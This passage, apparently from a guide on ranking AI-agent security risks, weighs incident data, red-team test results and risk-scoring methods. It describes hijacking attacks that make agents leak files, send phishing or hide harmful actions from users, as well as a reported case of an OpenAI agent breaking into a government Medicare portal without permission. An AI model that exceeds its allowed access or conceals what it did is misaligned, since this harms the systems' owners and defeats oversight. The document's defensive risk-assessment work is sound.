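recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody reports

Suppose attackers hijack agents 1,000 times in a year. Victims notice 10% of the attacks and report 20% of those, which produces 20 incident records. In the same year, agents give 200 seriously wrong answers. Users notice 80% of them and report 50% of those, which produces 80 records. The records then contain four times as many wrong answers as hijackings, even though hijackings were five times as common.

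Real differences could easily be this large. A false answer is visible to the person who reads it, whereas a hijacked assistant can forward mail and still answer its user correctly. A company that notices a theft may prefer not to publicise it. Many AI vendors have no public channel for reports, so outside researchers may have nowhere to send them.

Vulnerability databases have a different bias because they record discovered flaws whether or not an attacker has used them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry even though Microsoft found no sign of exploitation. A count that treats such an entry and a real theft as one incident each partly measures how hard researchers have looked for flaws.

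OWASP also left out 1,075 records, or 14% of the total, because they lacked detail. This could undercount prompt injection more than other entries, because a victim may know that an agent sent out a file without ever finding the text that caused it.

### One incident under several headings

Prompt injection may also be rare in the data because OWASP counted it under other categories. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, conditions that amplify the damage in the middle, and final impacts at the centre. A single attack can pass through all three rings.

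EchoLeak went from prompt injection through automatic image loading to disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier that has to choose one label could reasonably choose any of the three. If it usually picks the final impact, because reports describe that most clearly, prompt injection will almost disappear from the count however often attackers use it.

This would explain the low count even if defences had no effect. OWASP could test the explanation by labelling the way in, the amplifier and the impact separately in each record, then counting only the ways in. Until someone does this, the low rank by incidents is weak evidence that prompt injection is rare.

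The Misinformation entry, by contrast, covers any credible but wrong output, and many such errors involve no attacker. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. Such errors are a good reason to check an agent's output, but they are weak evidence of how often attackers use a compromised agent to manipulate people. A team that ranks compromises should therefore remove them before it counts.

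### Counts and harm

Counting incidents gives each one the same weight. A hundred false tickets like Invicti's would count as a hundred incidents and take up 300 hours of engineers' time, a large but recoverable loss. A leak of 300 patients' psychiatric records would count as only one incident, even though nobody could undo it.

Weighting each record by its loss would help, but public descriptions of incidents often omit what the victim lost. Still, one confirmed case proves that a harm is possible, and a detailed account of it can help estimate the size of the harm. Once a team has removed duplicates and flaws that nobody exploited, the number of similar cases is a minimum for how often the harm happens.

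This evidence is most convincing for excessive agency. Practitioners ranked it high, incidents supported that ranking, and its rise fits the spread of agents with real permissions. A high rank also benefits companies that sell controls for agents. OWASP (2026) lists Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, as an executive at the security company Exabeam, and other security companies sponsor the project. These ties are a reason to examine the method, but commercial interest is a less likely explanation for this rank because the votes and incidents agree.

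### Attack success and the attacker's goal

Attack tests avoid some of these problems because the testers know about every attempt, including the failed ones. But success rates depend heavily on what the attacker wants the agent to do and how hard the attacker tries.

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). Its staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test in which an agent working on an ordinary task meets an attacker's instructions in the material it reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After the staff developed new attacks for this model, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The agent had not changed, so a team that tried only the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the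 likelihood of a successful attack.

The Institute also added three more harmful goals to the test:

- running a program from an untrusted address;
- sending the user's cloud files to a stranger in bulk;
- sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet that day.

The agent often complied with each goal, but success varied among them. The Institute recommended examining the result for each goal as well as the average.

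The average attack success rate was 57% when the attacker had one attempt and 80% when the attacker had 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded within five attempts. The 20% that still failed after 25 attempts suggest that the agent almost always resisted attacks on some combinations of task and goal, while attacks on others succeeded quickly. A team that applied the 57% average to every impact category would therefore overrate some harms and underrate others.

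Public competitions involve far more attackers. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, invited people to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. The goals included accessing private data, making illicit payments and breaking regulations. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but most agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

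The number of successful attacks for each goal doesn't measure harm, and it measures difficulty only roughly, because participants choose where to spend their time and prizes influence that choice. If a thousand people attack a payment tool and ten attack a calendar, the payment tool will probably have more recorded failures even if it is safer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition with a stricter definition of success. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both, so the order of the models matters less now than that all 13 failed at times. The result also supports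 the concern about reporting bias, because victims who saw no sign of an attack would have little reason to report one.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that the attacker's goal matters partly because some requests look more suspicious. Text posing as the user nearly always worked when the attacker asked for ordinary tasks, while standard injections almost never made GPT-5.4 run a dangerous command. The tests used different attacks and models, so the goal can't explain the whole difference. Still, an email assistant forwards messages every day but has no normal reason to wipe a disk, so a model is more likely to notice a request to wipe one.

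A test with a harmless goal, such as sending a greeting, will probably overestimate how easily an attacker could make the agent destroy a database. A test that openly asks for destruction may underestimate it, because an attacker could describe the same deletion as routine cleanup. Testers should therefore use the goal described in the finding and word it as a patient attacker would.

### What to do when votes, incidents and tests disagree

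A disagreement usually has a cause that the team can look for.

| Pattern | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High in votes, few incidents, tests succeed | Victims don't notice or report the attacks, or few attackers have tried | The company's own logs, including blocked attempts |
| High in votes, few incidents, tests fail | Defences work, the fear is out of date, or the tests were weak | The same test with defences off, then with new attacks |
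| Low in votes, many incidents | Voters have overlooked the harm, or most cases are minor or have no attacker | The records again, without accidents and with losses noted |
| Low in votes, few incidents, tests succeed | The attack is new, or the attacker gains little from it | What the agent's permissions would let an attacker do next |

The team can then proceed as follows:

1. Describe the finding by its impact, and discard evidence about a different impact. A vote on prompt injection in general says almost nothing about one agent that can leak one database.
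2. Set the severity from what the victim would lose. Votes, incident counts and success rates should not change it, though a well-documented case may correct the estimate of the loss.
3. Set the likelihood mainly from tests on the company's own agent, with its real permissions and defences. Allow for as many attempts as an attacker could afford.
4. Use incidents to raise the likelihood if they show that attackers already do this. Don't lower it because the records are empty, unless somebody would have noticed and reported an attack.
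5. Use votes to choose what to test next, and rely on them for a rating only where there is no better evidence.
6. If the disagreement remains, record the range of likelihoods, plan for the higher end when the harm is irreversible, and set a date for another test.

Suppose a support agent can be tricked by email into leaking a customer's medical records. The company's staff rank the problem low, nobody has reported a case, and the attack works in one of 50 tests. If the true success rate is 2% and an attacker can send 100 emails without being blocked, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. The team should therefore rate the attack as likely, despite the staff's ranking and the lack of reported cases. One success in 50 tests gives only a rough estimate, so the team should also run more tests. Meanwhile, it can limit how many emails a stranger may send to the agent.

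## Putting unlike harms in one order

A team that has rated each finding's severity and likelihood still has to decide whether a leak of medical records ranks above a forged payment or a month of slanted advice.

### Why the categories resist comparison

Harms are measured in different units, such as money for a runaway bill, hours for an outage, and the number of people affected for a leak. They also fall on different people. The owner of an agent pays its computing bill, but customers suffer most from a leak of their records, and the volunteer who cleaned up DseWiki had no connection with OpenAI.

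Some categories of harm are also ways to cause others. A stolen key matters because of what it gives access to, so a team that lists the key and the data it protects as separate harms may count the same loss twice.

Differences in how long harms take to detect also distort the comparison, because a team that counts only the losses it knows about will rank visible harms, such as a runaway bill, too high.

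Finally, people refuse to trade off some harms. A clinic director who can say what an hour of downtime costs may reject the question of how much money would make up for publishing a patient's psychiatric history.

### Seven findings in one purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and web pages, compares offers and prepares orders. The company's security team has one finding in each impact category. All the figures are invented.

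| Finding | Impact category | Chance per year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted folder | Destruction | 10% | $30,000 |
| Leaked customer data | Data theft | 5% | $800,000 |
| Stolen cloud key | Credential theft | 5% | $500,000 |
| Forged payment request | Impersonation | 10% | $150,000 |
| Runaway bill | Resource abuse | 20% | $12,000 |
| Disabled agent | Damage to the agent itself | 20% | $8,000 |
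| Biased supplier advice | Manipulation | 10% | $90,000 |

In this base case, the folder has a recent backup, the key gives access to the company's servers but not its customer database, and the biased advice affects one contract before somebody notices.

### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

Many teams would rate each finding from 1 to 4 for probability and for loss, then multiply the two ratings. These ratings are ordinal, meaning they show which findings rank higher but not by how much. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and any other four increasing numbers would record the same judgements.

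Averages therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the levels. Suppose one agent has a Low finding and a Critical one, and another agent has two High findings. If the four levels are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, the averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second agent looks worse. Numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 10 keeps the levels in the same order, but the averages become 5.5 and 3, so the first agent looks worse. A team can safely sort ordinal ratings or count the findings at each level, but it can't safely average them.

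Multiplication has the same flaw. In the table below, a yearly chance of 2% to just under 10% is rated 2, 10% to just under 20% is rated 3, and anything higher is rated 4. A loss below $10,000 is rated 1. Level 2 starts at $10,000, and each later level starts at ten times the minimum of the previous one. The last column is the actual probability times the actual loss.

| Finding | Probability rating | Loss rating | Product of ratings | Expected yearly loss |
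|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked customer data | 2 | 3 | 6 | $40,000 |
| Stolen cloud key | 2 | 3 | 6 | $25,000 |
| Forged payment request | 3 | 3 | 9 | $15,000 |
| Biased supplier advice | 3 | 2 | 6 | $9,000 |
| Deleted folder | 3 | 2 | 6 | $3,000 |
| Runaway bill | 4 | 2 | 8 | $2,400 |
| Disabled agent | 4 | 1 | 4 | $1,600 |

The runaway bill scores higher than the customer data, although its expected loss is about a seventeenth as large. The customer data ties with the deleted folder. Of the 21 pairs of findings, ranking by the products puts nine in the right order, reverses six and ties six. A team that broke each tie by tossing a coin would get about 12 pairs right, compared with 10 or 11 if it tossed a coin for every pair.

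Renumbering the loss levels as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would give the customer data 200 points and the runaway bill 40. That corrects the order of these two findings, but the team has learned nothing new about either of them.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the tables many organisations use to turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

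Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. For example, suppose a matrix has thresholds at a probability of 50% and a loss of $50,000. A finding is Low if it falls below both thresholds and Medium if it exceeds only one.

- A 65% chance of losing $10,000 is Medium, with an expected loss of $6,500.
- A 35% chance of losing $40,000 is Low, with an expected loss of $14,000.
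- A 10% chance of losing $65,000 is Medium, with an expected loss of $6,500.

The matrix ranks the largest risk last, whereas even a random order would sometimes rank it first. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that such mixtures, in which the more likely harms are less severe, are quite common. The purchasing agent has one too, since its two most likely findings are also its two least costly.

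Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations and warns that they can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. But honest and experienced raters would get the same wrong order for the purchasing agent, because the error comes from the multiplication. Poor design adds further errors. An article on risk management in JPT, a petroleum-industry journal, reports that most of the published matrices it examined coloured their cells inconsistently, with some red ones less risky than yellow ones.

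Agent scores have this weakness too. The formula behind OWASP's AIVSS scores adds up ten ordinal ratings, each "none", "partial" or "full".

### Expected loss in money

Probabilities and dollar amounts can be multiplied because their ratios mean something: a 10% chance is twice a 5% chance, and $800,000 is twice $400,000. The result is the average yearly loss over many years or many similar companies:

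expected loss = chance per year × loss if it happens

For the purchasing agent, this puts the customer data first, followed by the cloud key, the forged payment request, the biased advice, the deleted folder, the runaway bill and the disabled agent. The order depends on facts about the system, and changing any of them can change the top of the list.

| One changed fact | New expected loss | Change of place |
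|---|---|---|
| The folder has no backup, so its deletion costs $600,000 | $60,000 | Deleted folder, from fifth to first |
| The biased advice affects ten contracts, not one | $90,000 | Biased advice, from fourth to first |
| The key also opens the customer database, and a thief would copy it half the time | $45,000 | Cloud key, from second to first |
| The bank blocks any payment above $20,000 | $2,000 | Forged payment request, from third to sixth |

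These changes concern one company's backups, contracts, keys and bank, so a published list of agent risks could not include them. None of them involves a new attack or a better model.

The deleted folder would rank first if its loss exceeded $400,000, so the team doesn't need to know the exact loss from a deletion without backups. Biased advice would rank first if it affected five contracts.

Stating risks in dollars also lets a team compare each risk with the cost of reducing it. Suppose calling suppliers to confirm payment requests costs $1,000 a year and eliminates the $15,000 risk, while isolating the customer database costs $30,000 a year and eliminates the $40,000 risk. The calls save a net $14,000 and the isolation saves a net $10,000. If the team can do only one this year, it should make the calls, even though the customer data is the larger risk. Cox argues that the categories in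 a risk matrix can't guide such spending effectively.

The inputs to expected loss are often guesses, but a guess can be stated as a range. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends value ranges and probability distributions that carry the uncertainty through the whole analysis. If the chance of each theft could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the customer data has an expected loss of $16,000 to $80,000 and the key $10,000 to $50,000. These ranges overlap, so the team can't tell which theft should come first. If the chance that somebody disables the agent is between 10% and 40%, its expected loss is $800 to $3,200, which is below either range. The team can therefore rank the disabled agent behind both thefts, even with rough guesses, and spend its time investigating the thefts.

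Expected loss also hides how bad the worst outcome could be. A 0.1% chance of losing $40 million has the same $40,000 expected loss as the customer data, but it could bankrupt the company. The team should list the full loss next to the expected loss and treat separately any finding that could close the business, however unlikely.

A third problem is whose losses the team counts. Suppose the $800,000 covers only the company's legal and technical costs, and the leak also costs each of 20,000 customers $50 in fraud and lost time. The total loss is then $1.8 million, and the expected loss is $90,000. A company that leaves out its customers' losses will invest too little in protecting them. This is a mistake in applying the method, and the team can correct it by including everyone's losses.

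### Chains and double counting

If the cloud key also opens the customer database, the company can lose its customer data in two ways. The agent may send the data out directly, with an expected loss of $40,000, or a thief may use the key to copy it, which adds 5% × 50% × $800,000 = $20,000.

A team could reasonably enter $60,000 for customer data, covering both the direct leak and copying with the key, and $45,000 for the key, covering everything it opens. These entries add up to $105,000, but the expected loss is $85,000, because both include the $20,000 from data copied with the key. The team should instead enter each loss once, under the finding whose repair would prevent it, which gives $40,000 for the direct leak and $45,000 for the key.

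Repairs can overlap even when the losses don't. Suppose the team can afford three repairs from this list:

| Repair | Yearly loss it prevents by itself |
|---|---|
| Remove the key from the agent's reach | $45,000 |
| Block the direct leak of customer data | $40,000 |
| Stop the key from opening the customer database | $20,000 |
| Confirm payment requests by phone | $15,000 |

The first three repairs save $85,000 rather than the $105,000 they appear to save, because limiting what the key opens saves nothing more once the key is out of reach. Replacing the third repair with the phone calls brings the savings to $100,000.

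*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that when repairs have uncertain but correlated benefits, working down a priority list from the top does not reliably select the set of repairs that does the most good. A team should therefore use its ranking to decide which repairs to consider, then estimate the benefit of the whole set.

### Harms that people will not price

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His test is to improve one option slightly. If the two had been equally good, the improved option would now be better than the other, so if it isn't, they were not equal.

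The test works for harms too. Suppose an assessor compares publishing 300 patients' psychiatric records with stealing $2 million from the clinic, and judges neither to be worse. Now suppose the thief takes $2,010,000 instead, which is clearly worse than taking $2 million. If the two original harms were equally bad, the extra $10,000 would make the theft worse than publishing the records, which few people would accept. So publishing the records is not equivalent to losing $2 million or, by the same reasoning, any other exact amount.

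A defender of expected loss could reply that the assessor doesn't know the price well enough to notice a difference of $10,000. This explains many hard cases, and better information about what happened to earlier victims would narrow the range. But it's less convincing when the assessor knows all the consequences and still hesitates. Raz also argued that refusing to trade can be part of valuing something. For example, someone who would give up a friend for money is not much of a friend. A doctor's duty of confidentiality seems similar, since a clinic willing to sell its patients' records for enough money isn't treating them as confidential.

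A team can sometimes rank harms that have no common unit. If one leak affects more people, costs more money and lasts longer than another, the team can rank it as worse. When neither harm is worse on every count, no calculation will give the answer, so someone with the authority to decide has to choose and record the reason.

A breach in Australia in 2026 shows what a loss estimate can leave out. No attacker was involved, but the agent did what a hijacked one might do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament:

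1. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.
2. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.
3. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
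4. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later.
5. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything or kept its access. An assessor who added up the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the portal would probably reach a total far below the cost of a leak of patient records.

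According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" and said it was "minor in terms of direct implications". The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reports that the planned rules would require AI companies to notify the government quickly of such incidents, and that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

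The two judgements are consistent. Part of the objection was about risk, because Albanese added that a similar incident elsewhere might have more serious effects. A loss estimate can include that risk by raising the probability of a worse breach. The objection was also that a company's agent had entered a government system without permission and that the government had to wait 83 days to hear about it. Both would be wrong even if the portal had contained only public statistics.

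Pricing the breach by adding up the costs of the apology, the inquiry and the new regulation would measure the reaction instead of the wrong itself. If OpenAI had never told anyone and nobody had found out, the estimated harm would have been smaller, even though concealing the breach would have made OpenAI's conduct worse.

### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) sets a deadline based on the assessor's answers to a few questions, without using scores. Carnegie Mellon University created the system in 2019 with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

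Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, argue that a team needs to decide what to do, and that converting a score into a decision creates false precision. They report that assessors' CVSS scores are typically off by 1.5 to 2.5 points, enough to make all scores in the Medium band equivalent. In SSVC, the method they propose, findings with the same outcome have the same priority, and the team can fix them in whatever order is convenient.

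CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives a tree for organisations that run software and have to decide when to repair it. It asks four questions:

1. Exploitation: are attackers already using the flaw, is there a public demonstration or well-known method, or neither?
2. Exposure: is the system open to the internet, partly restricted or tightly controlled?
3. Automation: can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
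4. Human impact: how badly would the attack harm people or the organisation's essential work, from low to very high?

The possible outcomes are to defer the repair, do it during regular maintenance, do it "out of cycle" (sooner than usual, with overtime if necessary), or do it immediately, even if normal operations have to pause.

Answering the questions requires more facts about the purchasing agent than the loss table provides. Suppose a hostile email or web page can trigger every attack except the deletion, which requires a file in a restricted shared folder. All seven attacks use well-known methods. The assessor also counts the biased advice as actively exploited, because Microsoft has found companies planting recommendations in AI assistants. The forged request and the deletion require research on each target, so an attacker can't reliably automate them. Losing control of the servers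 would stop the company's ordering, which is essential to its work, and would cause limited harm to the people who depend on it.

| Finding | Exploitation | Exposure | Automation | Human impact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cloud key | Known method | Open | Yes | High | Out of cycle |
| Biased supplier advice | Active | Open | Yes | Low | Out of cycle |
| Leaked customer data | Known method | Open | Yes | Medium | Scheduled |
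| Forged payment request | Known method | Open | No | Low | Scheduled |
| Runaway bill | Known method | Open | Yes | Low | Scheduled |
| Disabled agent | Known method | Open | Yes | Low | Scheduled |
| Deleted folder | Known method | Restricted | No | Low | Defer |

The customer data drops from first place into the second group, alongside the runaway bill and the disabled agent. The biased advice rises from fourth place into the first group because attackers already use the method. If the assessor decided that Microsoft's report was about a different technique and changed "active" to "known method", the biased advice would be scheduled too.

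The facts that reordered the expected losses affect the tree's outcomes differently. If the folder had no backup and the company could not place orders without it, the human impact would rise to medium and the outcome would move from defer to scheduled, which is still below the first group. If the biased advice affected ten contracts, its outcome would stay the same, because the tree doesn't take into account how much money the company loses. If the customer data included medical histories and the assessor judged the harm to patients to be critical, the leak would move to out of cycle without anyone having to put a monetary value on that harm.

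This last result is the best argument for using a tree. The assessor can recognise a serious harm to people in words, and anyone who disagrees with the outcome can see which answer produced it. A company can also change the table. Spring and colleagues designed their trees for organisations with a moderate tolerance for risk, and advise other organisations to adapt them.

A decision tree still compares unlike harms. CERT/CC rates human impact as very high if the harm to safety is catastrophic or if the organisation fails in its mission, so a catastrophe for the public and the collapse of one company's work get the same rating. Treating them as equal is a judgement, but a reader can find it in the table and object to it more easily than if it were a weight inside a formula.

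The tree is also coarse. Of its 72 possible combinations of answers, 42 end in "scheduled" and only three in "immediate", all of which require active exploitation of an open system. A flaw that could cause severe harm can go unrepaired for a long time if nobody has exploited it yet. According to a note with the tree, a very high human impact calls for out-of-cycle repair even without known exploitation, but the table assigns that result to only one of the six such combinations, the one where the system is open and the attack can be automated. In the other five, a potentially catastrophic flaw is left until regular maintenance. A company that adopts the tree should decide whether to follow the note or the table.

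Spring and colleagues describe their decision trees as hypotheses that need testing, so there's little reason to assume that the standard tree suits AI agents. OWASP is working with partners on an SSVC method for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS severity bands.

The choice of questions matters more than the use of a tree. A 2026 CISA directive tells US federal agencies how to prioritise security updates. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, urgency depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. These questions suit patches for ordinary software, but they would miss most of what matters for the purchasing agent. None covers who suffers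 or how much, and a weakness in one company's own agent will rarely be in a public catalogue.

### Severity bands with tie-breakers

A simpler method is to put the findings in severity bands and order each band by rules that the team has agreed in advance. Suppose the company uses these bands for the loss from one event: Critical from $500,000, High from $100,000, Medium from $10,000 and Low below that. Within a band, it applies three tie-breakers in order:

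1. Irreversible harm to people outside the company comes first.
2. Harm that would probably go unnoticed for more than a week comes next.
3. If the findings are still tied, the likelier one comes first.

The customer data and the cloud key are both Critical, and the customer data ranks first because nobody can make it private again. The forged payment request is the only High finding. Of the three Medium findings, the biased advice ranks first because it would go unnoticed longest, followed by the runaway bill, with a 20% chance a year, and the deleted folder, with a 10% chance. The disabled agent is Low. Ranking by expected loss gives the same order, except that the deleted folder comes ahead of the runaway bill by only $600.

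With tie-breakers, a team can decide which Critical finding to address first without rating it as more severe than the others. OWASP's advice to treat scores in the same band as equal gives no basis for that choice. Tie-breakers also account for irreversibility and detection without converting either into dollars. But the order of the rules is a value judgement. If likelihood came first, the runaway bill would lead the Medium band. A team should fix its tie-breakers before seeing the findings, because otherwise it can produce almost any order it likes within a band.

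The main weakness of this method is that a finding stays in its band however likely or unlikely the harm is. A 0.1% chance of losing $500,000 would rank above a 50% chance of losing $150,000, although the expected losses are $500 and $75,000. The company could add a rule that moves a finding down one band if its yearly chance is below 1% and up one if it is above 30%. That would correct the order of this pair, but the label would then describe risk instead of severity, and the company should say so.

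When the range of a loss estimate spans two bands, the team can place the finding in the higher one until it has better evidence.

The Medicare breach would probably rank low by cost alone. A company that considers such an intrusion unacceptable can set a minimum severity instead of inventing a price. For example, it can rate any finding that lets its agent enter another organisation's system without permission as at least High. The rule needs a careful definition, or it will also cover an agent that opens a page the other organisation forgot to restrict. The company can then use expected loss to order the findings whose costs fall on the company itself, since dollar estimates are most complete for those.
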